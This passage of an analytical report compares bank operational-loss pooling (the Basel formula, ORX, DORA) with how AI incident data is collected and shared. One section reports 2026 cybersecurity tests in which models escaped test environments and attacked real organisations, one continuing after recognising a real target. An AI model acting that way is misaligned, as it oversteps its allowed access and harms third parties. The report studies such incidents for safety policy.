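Suppose a bank with a BIC of €1 billion has lost an average of €100 million a year. Its loss component is €1.5 billion, so LC / BIC is 1.5, and raising this to the power of 0.8 gives about 1.38. Adding e − 1, or 1.72, gives 3.10, whose natural logarithm is 1.13. The bank must hold €1.13 billion in capital, 13% more than its size alone would require. The table shows the capital required for the same bank with different losses.

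| Average yearly losses | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 | €541 million |
| €50 million | €750 million | 0.92 | €921 million |
| €67 million | €1 billion | 1.00 | €1,000 million |
| €100 million | €1.5 billion | 1.13 | €1,132 million |
| €200 million | €3 billion | 1.42 | €1,417 million |
| €400 million | €6 billion | 1.78 | €1,777 million |

The logarithm and the exponent of 0.8 both reduce the effect of losses on capital. An increase in annual losses from €100 million to €200 million raises capital by only 25%, and a bank that had lost nothing in ten years would still hold capital equal to 54% of its BIC.

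For a bank with a business indicator of €1 billion or less, the multiplier is normally 1 whatever its losses. A larger bank whose loss records don't meet the Committee's standards must hold at least its full BIC, and its supervisor may demand more. A larger bank therefore can't benefit from having few recorded losses unless its records meet those standards. Supervisors may let a bank drop an old loss that is no longer relevant, such as one from a business it has sold. This solves part of the problem of old lawsuits, but the Committee expects such exclusions to be rare and banks to disclose them.

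The formula uses no scenarios, control factors or losses from other banks. Where the new rules apply, joining a pool therefore no longer helps a bank lower its required capital, which was the oldest regulatory reason for pooling. Members can still use the data to compare themselves with their peers and to write scenarios, and ORX's database has continued to grow.

### The case for keeping the models

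Peters and colleagues defended the AMA in July 2016, while the Committee was consulting on a draft of the new formula. They argued that the draft would be unstable, ignore differences in risk and discard three of the four kinds of information that banks had spent years learning to collect.

To test stability, they simulated 1,000 years of losses for three banks whose risks never changed. Each bank had about 1,000 losses a year, roughly ten of them from a heavy-tailed distribution. Capital under the draft formula could more than double from one year to the next by chance. This test was too harsh on the formula. All three banks had a business indicator of €2 billion, but the one with the largest losses lost about €0.8 billion to €1.1 billion a year on average, more than a real bank of that size could sustain. In a second test, they chose a business indicator of €14.7 billion to fit the simulated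 bank's risk, and capital still rose in some years to about double its long-run average.

The Committee then changed the formula in ways that weaken the objection. In the draft, a loss above €100 million counted 19 times in the loss component, while a loss below €10 million counted only seven times. In the final version every loss counts 15 times, and the exponent of 0.8 is new. If the bank with a BIC of €1 billion and average losses of €100 million a year, none of them above €10 million, suffered one further loss of €1 billion, its capital would rise by 58% under the draft formula and by 25% under the final one. To double its capital in a single year, the bank would have to lose an extra €2.2 billion under the draft and about €7.8 billion under the final version, which is more than its business indicator.

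They also showed that the draft penalised banks for being large. In one example, a bank needed €5.77 billion of capital, while two banks, each with half its size and half its losses, needed €5.39 billion between them, a difference of 7%. With the same inputs, the final formula gives €4.57 billion and €4.51 billion, a difference of about 1%.

Their objection about incentives applies to the final formula too. When a bank's own losses directly raise its required capital, it gains by recording fewer of them. Peters and colleagues say a bank could do this by ignoring losses, splitting them up or moving them to other risk categories. If the bank in the table left a single €100 million loss out of its records, its required capital would fall by about €37 million for as long as the loss would have stayed in the ten-year window. Hiding such a loss from auditors would be hard, but classifying it as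 a credit loss might not be, because the boundary is often debatable. The AMA created a similar incentive, but the effect of one record on a model was less predictable.

The formula also uses only a bank's total losses. Two banks that average €100 million a year in losses over ten years get the same multiplier, even if one loses it steadily to card fraud and the other lost €1 billion to a single rogue trader. A bank that fixes a serious weakness sees no benefit until the old losses drop out of the ten-year average. *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), a critique by risk staff at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, makes the same complaint, that the draft did not link the capital a bank needs to what its managers do. It also found that capital generally varied more between banks under the draft than when banks fitted curves to their losses, although the Committee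 wanted it to vary less.

Peters and colleagues proposed standardising the AMA instead of abolishing it. Every bank would model the same 56 cells, using one family of curves for frequency and another for severity, the same fitting method, and a core list of control factors chosen by the regulator. This would have removed much of the variety that the 2009 survey found. But a bank with five large losses would still have had an unreliable estimate, because standardising the method would not have added data on large losses. The plan also let each bank decide whether to use Bayesian methods, which are the most systematic way to bring in external data and expert opinion, so banks would have continued to use pooled data in different ways.

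The critics were right that the new formula captures less about a bank's risks than a good model would. But regulators couldn't easily tell a good model from one that merely suited the bank, and a crude formula that every bank applies in the same way at least avoids that problem.

### The choices made in the EU, the UK and the US

The Basel standard lets national supervisors set the multiplier at 1 for every bank. Capital then depends only on the size of the business, not on past losses.

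The EU took this option. Under its rules, the bank in the table holds €1 billion whether it loses nothing or €400 million a year. This removes the reward for hiding losses, but also any reward for avoiding them. Banks with a business indicator of at least €750 million must still calculate their annual operational losses and keep a ten-year loss data set, according to the EBA. A bank with an indicator below €1 billion can ask for an exemption if the calculation would be unduly burdensome. The EBA's examples are a bank that has just crossed the threshold through a merger, which can be exempt for up to three years, and one that has crossed it only temporarily.

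Under the Basel standard, every bank with a business indicator above €1 billion must publish its total losses for each of the past ten years, even where the multiplier is fixed at 1. A large bank's total for 2024 may appear in its own disclosures, although the individual events stay confidential.

Britain has made the same choice as the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set the multiplier at 1 in the near-final rules it issued in December 2023. Its new regime is due to start in January 2027.

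The United States is still replacing its models. Its largest and most international banks currently calculate their capital ratios with both standard formulas and their own models, and must meet the stricter result, as Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) explains. Regulators proposed a replacement in 2023, but it failed after opposition from Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors. In March 2026 they withdrew it and proposed another, under which these banks would make one calculation and use a formula for operational risk, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026).

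Only one governor voted against the new version, and the Mondaq article predicted that regulators would complete it in 2026. But *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) points out that the proposal sets no compliance date, which makes it harder for risk teams to get money for the work. In July, the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) still described the rules as proposals.

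### Reports to supervisors that become public totals

Regulators have also collected records of failures without using them to set capital. The EU's DORA, which works very differently from a pool, requires financial firms to report each major technology incident to their national authority. That authority passes the details to the three European supervisory authorities, which must publish an anonymised summary once a year.

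| | ORX's loss pool | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Banks that choose to join | Every firm that the law covers |
| What they report | Events that cost at least €20,000 | Incidents that seriously affect critical systems, even if they cost nothing |
| When | Every quarter, once the loss is in the accounts | Within 24 hours of noticing the incident, then twice more |
| Who sees each report | Other members, without the bank's name | Supervisors, with the firm's name |
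| What others get | A free public summary, and fuller reports for sale | A free yearly report |

The reports get more detailed as the firm learns more. The initial notification is due within four hours of the firm deciding that the incident is major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm notices it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours. The final report, which gives the root cause, costs and repairs, is due a month after that.

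The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents*, published in June 2026, covers 3,383 incidents, an average of 0.18 per firm subject to the law. Banks accounted for more than 60% of them, an average of 0.57 per bank. The authorities warn against taking this as a sign that banks are weaker, because banks have had to report similar incidents since 2018, offer more digital services than most other firms and often share suppliers.

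The total counts reports rather than separate failures, because each firm hit by an event has to report it. On 27 February 2025 a faulty storage component took the euro area's main system for large payments offline for about ten hours, and on 28 April a power cut hit Spain and Portugal. Both events produced visible peaks in the monthly figures. Readers of the DORA report can't tell how many of the 3,383 reports describe the same few failures.

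The total is also incomplete because the authorities left out the incidents, about 15% of those notified, that had no final report by 5 February 2026. If the 3,383 are the other 85%, roughly 600 are missing. These may include some of the most complicated cases, which take longest to investigate. The figures for some sectors are also unreliable. One market data provider applied the criteria differently from everyone else for much of the year, which inflated its sector's total.

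Firms could choose more than one cause for each incident. They blamed half of the incidents on system failures, 32% on external events, 19% on faulty processes and 12% on human error. Almost a third of the incidents began with a failure at another company, such as a technology supplier. A supervisor can see from these reports that many firms depend on the same suppliers, which a single bank could not work out from its own records.

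The cost figures are much less reliable than a pool's. Nearly 40% of the reports gave a cost of zero, around 10% gave less than €1,000 and another 15% left the field empty. Some firms entered a date in the field for money recovered. Many of the zeros are probably wrong, because firms should count staff time spent on the incident. If the figures were right, about half of these incidents would fall far below ORX's threshold, so a loss pool would exclude them. A small loss can still come from a serious failure, so DORA probably captures many near misses that a pool can't.

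The published report is harder to learn from than a pool. It describes repairs only in general terms, saying that firms restored service first and later improved their monitoring, testing and control of software changes, so a bank could not learn from it which missing check had caused outages elsewhere. The authorities also suggest that the small share of cybersecurity incidents, 10%, may show that firms' defences work, but the share could also be small because firms have not yet noticed some attacks or wrongly judged them to be minor.

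Still, the European authorities published totals for the whole financial sector within six months of the end of the year, using mandatory reports from firms. Argentina's central bank, which also required reporting, had not returned combined data to its banks after more than six years. The difference is partly legal, since DORA requires the European authorities to publish an annual summary that includes the number of incidents and their nature, effects and costs. The authorities plan to improve the data in 2026 with a new reporting tool that checks entries automatically, and to follow up with firms whose final reports are overdue.

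## What incident data about AI is collected and shared today?

AI developers have no equivalent of ORX. An AI incident usually means a case where an AI system causes harm. Outsiders usually learn of these incidents from the press, and the best-known collections consist mainly of public reports. Six large developers exchange safety information in confidence, but more about weaknesses and threats than about incidents. A bank pool is useful because the firms that suffered the losses report them in confidence, on a common form, and with a measure of how much business they do. No AI collection has all four features.

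### Databases built from public reports

McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, when aviation and nuclear power kept systematic records of their failures but companies using AI were repeating each other's mistakes. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor runs, now maintains the database. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to accept it and how to classify it. The cases they handle include a recognition system that read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and criminals who used face-swapping software to get past financial identity checks.

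The database resembles ORX News more than ORX's pool because it names the companies and is biased towards failures that reach the press. Journalists write from outside the company, so they often can't tell which check failed.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that also draws mainly on public reports. It has published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, which McGregor says built on the database's work and led the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to start work on their own standards. Of the features of a bank pool, AI is therefore closest to having a common form, but the form does little good until companies fill it in.

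Neither collection records exposure, such as how many people use each system. Suppose a chatbot with 50 million users appears in a database 20 times and a rival with one million users appears twice. The first has ten times as many entries but only 0.4 per million users, compared with two for the rival. A rise in entries from one year to the next is also hard to interpret, because it could come from more failures, more use of AI or more interest from journalists.

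McGregor had expected companies and governments to collect incidents and share them with each other. Eight years later, he writes that this has not happened as he hoped, and he mainly blames the law. A person who sues for damages has to show harm, and a company that keeps a candid record of harm its product caused may have to hand it over in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the result. ORX's exemption for unsettled lawsuits guarded against the same legal risk. Many AI companies do keep records that partly serve the purpose, such as user complaints and bug reports, but don't call them incidents.

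Some laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, now require developers to report incidents to the authorities. According to McGregor, these laws cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and nobody has yet built the systems to collect, analyse and distribute such reports on a large scale.

### The exchange among developers

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs the closest thing to a pool. In July 2023, its founders gave it the job of setting up a channel for sharing safety information. The members' experts and lawyers then spent about a year working out what the channel should cover, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and all the member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025.

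The terms appear in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Members can share information of three kinds:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks

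Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A member that learned of a rival's weakness could therefore check its own model for the same flaw, but under the terms it could not use the information to win the rival's customers. Banks also worried that competitors would exploit what they shared, and ORX's rules address this mainly by hiding names.

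In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported on the first year of the Forum's information exchange. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and the Forum had used the exchange to write guidance on requests in biology and cybersecurity that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. The Forum says that the sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it doesn't say how many items were shared or how many members contributed, and it gives no example of an improvement. ORX, by contrast, publishes the number of events in its database and their total cost, so outsiders can at least see that banks are contributing.

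The Forum's three categories also leave out most of what a loss pool collects. A member might learn that a certain jailbreak works without learning how often anyone has used it or what harm followed. The Forum deliberately separates information sharing, which it treats as continuous and voluntary, from incident reporting, which it treats as a formal notice to an authority after a particular event. It argues that near misses are better suited to the voluntary channel, and that companies would share less if taking part could trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping that duty narrow, since they are the companies that would have to file the reports. But the argument fits the experience of banks, some of which may have held back losses for fear that the supervisor would see them.

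| Collection | Who reports | Confidential? | Common form? | Exposure recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORX's loss pool | The banks that lost the money | Yes | Yes | Yes, gross income |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly from public reports | No | Yes, but editors fill it in | No |
| OECD monitor | Nobody directly, as it draws on public reports | No | Yes | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | Yes | Shared categories, but no published form | None mentioned |

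### Do banks that invest in AI lose more?

None of the AI collections records how much AI each company uses, so they can't be used to tell whether heavier users have more incidents. A version of this question can be studied with bank supervisors' data. McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, compared the operational losses of 36 large American banking groups between 2010 and 2018 with the number of AI specialists each employed. The groups held about 82% of the industry's assets in 2018.

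The loss data came from reports that large banks must send to the Federal Reserve. McLemore and Mihov dropped losses below $20,000, the highest threshold any of the banks used, which left 259,408 events. They added up each bank's losses by the quarter in which the events began and divided each total by the bank's assets.

They measured AI investment as the share of a bank's staff who turned up in other researchers' search of about 535 million employee résumés for AI-related job titles, job descriptions, patents, publications and awards. The average was 0.065. If this is a percentage, as the description of the method suggests, it is about one employee in 1,500. The measure shows how many specialists a bank hired, which may differ from how much it used AI, since a bank can buy AI tools from a supplier.

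McLemore and Mihov found that banks with a larger share of AI staff had higher losses relative to their assets. They controlled for each bank's size, growth, profitability, income mix, patents, debt, bad loans and maturity mismatch between assets and debts, and for anything that affected all the banks in the same quarter. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of AI staff was associated with a 24% rise in quarterly losses the following year, or about $68,000 more per $1 billion of assets and $12 million more a quarter for the median bank. Banks with more AI staff had both more losses and larger ones.

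The next table splits the $68,000 by event type. The amounts are converted from the study's regression results. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this strong if AI staffing and losses were unrelated.

| Event type | Extra quarterly loss per $1 billion of assets | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | $23,900 | 5% |
| External fraud | $17,200 | 0.5% |
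| Execution, delivery and process management | $14,900 | 18% |
| Internal fraud | $12,600 | 31% |
| Business disruption and system failures | $700 | 9% |
| Damage to physical assets | −$300 | 29% |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | −$700 | 16% |

McLemore and Mihov attribute the overall result to client-related losses, external fraud and system failures, the three types of loss for which the link is statistically significant at the 10% level. They suggest that AI might cause such losses through biased lending decisions that lead to lawsuits, new openings for criminals, and conflicts with older systems. But system failures account for only about 1% of the extra losses. Execution errors and internal fraud account for about 40%, although those estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

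About 84% of the effect also comes from the largest 1% of loss events relative to the bank's size. McLemore and Mihov found that an increase of one standard deviation in AI staff was associated with 22% to 30% more tail events each quarter, depending on the threshold they used for a tail event. The effect was weaker at banks with strong risk management, though they had a measure of this for only 17 of the 36 banks, and that measure ended in 2013.

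### Did AI cause the extra losses?

Banks with heavy losses might hire AI specialists to prevent more of them, or a complex bank might have both more AI and more losses. McLemore and Mihov tried to separate these explanations with an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect losses only through AI hiring. They looked at where each bank's science and engineering staff had studied as of 2010. Universities that were already strong in AI research by then could train more specialists when demand grew a few years later. Banks that already hired from these universities found it easier to recruit AI specialists. Differences in AI staffing that come from these old ties can't be a response to later losses.

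This method gave an effect about twice as large as the first estimate. Comparing each bank only with itself over time gave a smaller effect, with losses rising about 16% for the same increase in AI staff. Banks' later AI hiring didn't predict their current losses, so losses probably weren't driving the hiring.

The causal claim still needs caution. The instrument has one value per bank, so the test compares 36 banks, however many quarters and events the data contains. It also assumes that ties to those universities affected losses only through AI. A bank that recruited many of their engineers in 2010 may also have had more complicated trading or technology, which could cause losses without any AI. The effect remained after McLemore and Mihov controlled for the universities' strength in computer science generally, the local labour market and each bank's losses in the previous decade. That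 weakens the objection, but with so few banks it can't be ruled out.

The timing of the losses is also puzzling. In McLemore and Mihov's analysis of yearly changes in AI staffing, losses rose only about a year after an increase and then returned to normal. They think this reflects temporary problems while a bank introduces new systems. That wouldn't explain the main result, which suggests that banks with more AI staff lost more year after year, unless those banks were still introducing new systems throughout the period. Another possible explanation for the higher losses is that banks with more data specialists find and record frauds that others miss, although Federal Reserve examinations should limit such differences.

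None of the loss records shows whether AI was involved, so a lawsuit over a biased lending model would look like any other lending lawsuit. The data also ends in 2018, before banks could use today's chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), so the 24% is not a forecast for banks that adopt them now.

The study was possible because the Federal Reserve's data identifies each bank, so McLemore and Mihov could match a bank's losses to its staff, its assets and the universities it hired from. They could not have done this with ORX's anonymised records, such as those that Aldasoro and colleagues used. An AI incident pool that hid its members' names from everyone, including the custodian, would also prevent such studies.

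### The testing incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, four developers revealed that their models had reached the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees, ran the tests. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes it as one of a small group of firms that assess models before release. In each test, Irregular gave a model a fictional target to attack in what was meant to be a closed environment.

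| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents |
| May | Google's incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate case, in which its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
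| Late July | Irregular notifies Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its case |
| 18 September | Google confirms its case |

In all four cases, Irregular had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The models at Anthropic and OpenAI had been told that they had no access. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and that a spokesperson for the firm called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. In September, Irregular confirmed that Google's case was part of the same issue (The Business Times, *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each also said that the fictional target happened to share its name with a real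 company or website.

Two other incidents that came to light around the same time had different causes. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI (2026), the post that covers the Irregular case, also describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the internet connection was deliberate, but the testers had not told the models clearly how they could use it. Classifying all of these in a database as "model reached outside systems during a test" would obscure the fact that they needed different remedies.

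### What could each developer have known?

A shared pool of incident data could not have warned developers in April and May, because none of its members had detected the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. If Anthropic had checked its records in April, Irregular might have closed the connection before Google's tests in May.

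Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had published the Hugging Face case two days earlier, and it found all three incidents by the following day. This is good evidence that one developer's public report can help another find its own failures, even though the causes differed. The Frontier Model Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but neither Anthropic's account nor OpenAI's mentions the Forum. The Forum's categories might not have covered the case anyway, because although a model's ability to attack real systems is a capability of concern, a testing firm's faulty network is neither a weakness in a model nor a threat to one.

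By late July, Irregular knew more about the incidents than any single developer. It told OpenAI that other labs had reported related incidents in the same environment, so OpenAI knew by 4 August at the latest that the problem was shared. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google already knew that it was affected. It said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, until The Wall Street Journal asked, as The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports. By then, Google was one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

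Google said the incidents didn't warrant disclosure because its model did no damage and stopped after identifying the systems as real. It had told the three affected organisations and the US authorities. A bank pool would probably have left the incidents out too, since ORX collects only losses of at least €20,000. But the fact that the model stopped was useful information for other developers. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model kept going after identifying its target as real, while the newest stopped. If Google's cases had been added in August, researchers would have had more evidence on whether newer models behave better, though still only from a few accidents and not a controlled comparison.

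Like a pool's custodian, Irregular received information about every member's failures and could see what they had in common. But unlike ORX's custodian, which had no part in the losses it handled, Irregular had caused the failure itself. The developers were also its customers, so it had reasons to say little.

Anthropic also published a measure of exposure: it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to the incidents. OpenAI's account and the press reports of Meta's and Google's cases give no comparable figure, so nobody can compare how likely each developer's models were to attack a real system when they could reach the internet.

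The number of victims is uncertain. Anthropic and Google each reported three affected organisations, and OpenAI and Meta appear to have had one each, for a total of at most eight. The total could be lower because Irregular may have given several developers the same fictional target, in which case their models could have attacked the same real company. Under ORX's 2011 rules, Anthropic's three incidents would count as a single event because they share a root cause. If all four developers had reported to such a pool, it would hold four records of one failure at a supplier, and members would need a way to see that the records were linked.

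## Would a bank-style pool work for AI incidents?

Most ideas for better reporting of AI incidents come from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. None of the main proposals uses bank loss pools as its model, although banks have shared records of their operational losses for about 25 years.

### What others have proposed

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes that US law require companies to report certain incidents. Employees, journalists and members of the public could report others. One authority would set minimum requirements for every body that collects reports, which CSET calls a "federated" system. The plan draws on healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. In healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced records that analysts couldn't compare. Transport has boards that investigate the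 root causes of accidents, and CSET wants one for AI. A follow-up, *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), lists what each report should contain, including near misses.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, but not banking. They found that one reporting system rarely works for both learning from failures and punishing them, because people stop volunteering information that could get them fined. They suggest a separate system for each. In aviation, for example, the regulator has NASA run its best-known voluntary scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, because NASA has no power over airlines. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that aviation also inspired the AI Incident Database.

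Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, wrote about finance but based their proposal on healthcare, aviation and the EU's rules on reporting trades. They searched regulators' websites and found 20 cases since 2010 in which trading algorithms had gone wrong, none of which appeared in the four AI incident databases they checked. They propose a global database that regulators would fill in, using what firms already report to them in confidence. Each record would give the region, the type of asset and the kind of AI system, with prices and volumes only as percentages. It would omit dates so that nobody could work out which firm was involved.

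Leaving out the date would protect a small incident better than a famous one, because readers can use any field that is still precise to try to identify the event, as in the invented Budapest fraud. A record of a fall of more than 10% in Asian shares would remind most traders of 5 August 2024, when Japanese shares plunged. Without dates, users also couldn't tell whether incidents were becoming more common or whether ten records came from the same afternoon. Yet Gupta and colleagues suggest that central banks could use the database to monitor markets in real time. They tested their design on 2,999 artificial records that software had generated from the 20 real cases, so the patterns they found may come from the software and not from markets.

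The proposal most like a pool comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that insurers combine public reports with their customers' private records and claims. The plan is modelled on CyberAcuView, a partnership that large cyber insurers formed in 2021 to analyse their data together. The paper also recommends a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, the American standards agency, and a law requiring companies to disclose severe incidents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if the market for AI insurance grows.

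Aviation incident reports are good at explaining how things go wrong. A bank pool also records what each failure cost, and members use those amounts to estimate how large future losses could be. The table compares the features that made this possible with what AI companies have now.

| Feature | Banks | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 80 in ORX's global banking service | Six developers in the Frontier Model Forum |
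| Unit of severity | Gross loss in euros | None agreed |
| Exposure indicator | Gross income | None agreed |
| Stability | Records stay useful for about ten years | Records may age within months |
| Independence | Mostly separate systems and staff | Shared models, cloud providers and contractors |
| Legal protection | Banks can delay reporting provisions for lawsuits | No agreed rule |
| Outside reason to join | The chance of a lower capital charge, until regulators dropped the AMA | Weak so far |

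### Five developers and thirty incidents

Suppose five frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, shared complete records for three years, giving 15 firm-years of data. If none of them had suffered a certain kind of disaster, the 3/*n* rule would put its rate below 0.2 a year for each developer. At that rate, the five would expect one disaster a year between them, so three years without one would offer little reassurance. The 80 banks in the earlier example could rule out any rate above about 0.004 a year, roughly 50 times lower.

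Now suppose the developers did have 30 severe incidents in three years, and that the costs followed the same curve as the banks' losses, with a threshold and a scale of €1 million and a tail shape of 0.8. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow such a curve, but assuming so allows a fair comparison. The standard error of the tail shape would be 1.8/√30, or about 0.33. The table shows how this error affects the estimate of an extreme loss, here the amount that one severe incident in 500 exceeds. The ranges cover one standard error either way.

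| Data | Severe incidents | Standard error | Range of the shape | Range of the extreme loss | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 banks, ten years | 400 | 0.09 | 0.71 to 0.89 | €116 million to €283 million | 2.4 |
| Five developers, three years | 30 | 0.33 | 0.47 to 1.13 | €38 million to €990 million | 26 |
| Five developers, latest year only | 10 | 0.57 | 0.23 to 1.37 | €15 million to €3.6 billion | About 240 |

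At ten severe incidents a year, the developers would expect to exceed the extreme loss about once every 50 years. With three years of data, they could only estimate that loss as somewhere between €38 million and 26 times that amount. The range for the shape parameter extends above 1, so they couldn't say whether the average loss was finite. They would need 400 severe incidents to match the banks' precision, which would take 40 years, and by then most of the records would describe systems no longer in use.

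A small pool is much better at spreading knowledge of causes. Suppose a fault has a 10% chance of causing trouble at any one developer in a given year. A developer that relies on its own experience has a 10% chance of learning about the fault that year. If five developers share what they find, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them runs into it, and the others can then check their own systems. One good report is enough for this, without any estimate of the tail.

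Five members could hardly stay anonymous to each other, though. ORX accepted old loss histories only when at least four banks submitted them together, and four members would be most of this pool. A developer reading someone else's record would have four candidates, and a detail such as the type of product might narrow them to one. The small pool would encourage honesty in one way, because members would quickly notice if a developer stopped reporting. That matters because, in the reporting game between banks, the threat of retaliation worked only if cheating was detected.

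Deployers, the companies that use AI in their own products and operations, could make the pool far larger. If 800 joined and each had one severe incident every two years, like the banks in the example, they would record 400 in a single year, as many as the 80 banks had in ten. But the calculation would assume that a hospital, a law firm and an online shop shared one severity curve. Even six large international banks, which were probably more alike than a hospital and a shop, had tail shapes ranging from 0.50 to 0.86.

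Companies that build similar systems can differ too. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar age and ability. The results varied widely between developers, apparently because some had stronger safeguards.

### How bad was it, and for whom?

A bank's operational losses eventually appear in its own accounts, but much of the harm from AI falls on someone other than the company that built the system. Wei and Heim mention a fraud in which criminals used AI to steal $25.6 million, and the developer may have lost nothing. If developers pooled only their own losses, as banks do, this fraud would be missing from the pool.

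Some AI failures may never be recorded in anyone's accounts. Trout and colleagues point out that agents often produce plausible but wrong work while appearing to run normally. A bank that pays a supplier twice will probably find the error when it reconciles its books, but a company whose agent has given customers slightly wrong advice for six months may have no records that would reveal the problem.

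Dixon and Frase list seven severity factors, including the number of people exposed, how long the harm lasted and whether anyone can repair it, but don't reduce them to one unit. These would all be useful to an investigator, but an analyst can't rank incidents by severity when one scores high on duration and another on the number of people. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, suggest four levels, from low to critical. A pool could count the critical incidents each year, but it couldn't fit a tail distribution to them, because the label doesn't show whether the worst was twice or 100 times as bad as the next. Agarwal and Nene also found that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC, another public collection, had a field for severity or for causes.

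Trout and colleagues would record estimated losses in money, the obvious unit for insurers. The sums are already large. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. But insurers have little interest in harms that nobody can sue over, so a database built for them would leave out problems such as a gradual loss of trust in the news.

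Even so, money is probably the best measure of severity for a pool. ORX's gross loss was a crude measure that excluded forgone business, but members could compare their losses because they all used the same rules. An AI pool could record the financial cost to whoever bore it, and list deaths, injuries and the number of people affected separately. It would then have a severity curve for financial harm only, and have to handle the other harms case by case.

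Analysts also disagree about what to count. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's monitor separates incidents from hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor's software groups news articles within a moving four-day window. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), it can therefore mistake later coverage of an event for a new event. AIAAIC lists smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre. Agarwal and Nene consider this listing an error because no AI application caused the smog.

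ORX's rule that members group losses under one root event would apply to AI with little change. If a faulty model update leads to 3,000 wrong refunds, they count as one event with 3,000 effects, like the overcharges to 40,000 credit card customers.

### Which measure of use?

AI companies can measure their activity more easily than banks can, because their servers count queries, users and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). But it is hard to choose which count to use. In the invented example below, two developers each have ten incidents a year. One runs a chatbot that answers in ten seconds, and the other runs agents that work for an hour on each task.

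| | Chatbot developer | Agent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Hours of operation | 2.8 million | 10 million |
| Incidents per million requests | 0.01 | 1 |
| Incidents per million hours | 3.6 | 1 |

The agent developer looks 100 times worse per request, and the chatbot developer looks almost four times worse per hour. Both measures are valid, but a pool that adopted only one would favour one kind of company.

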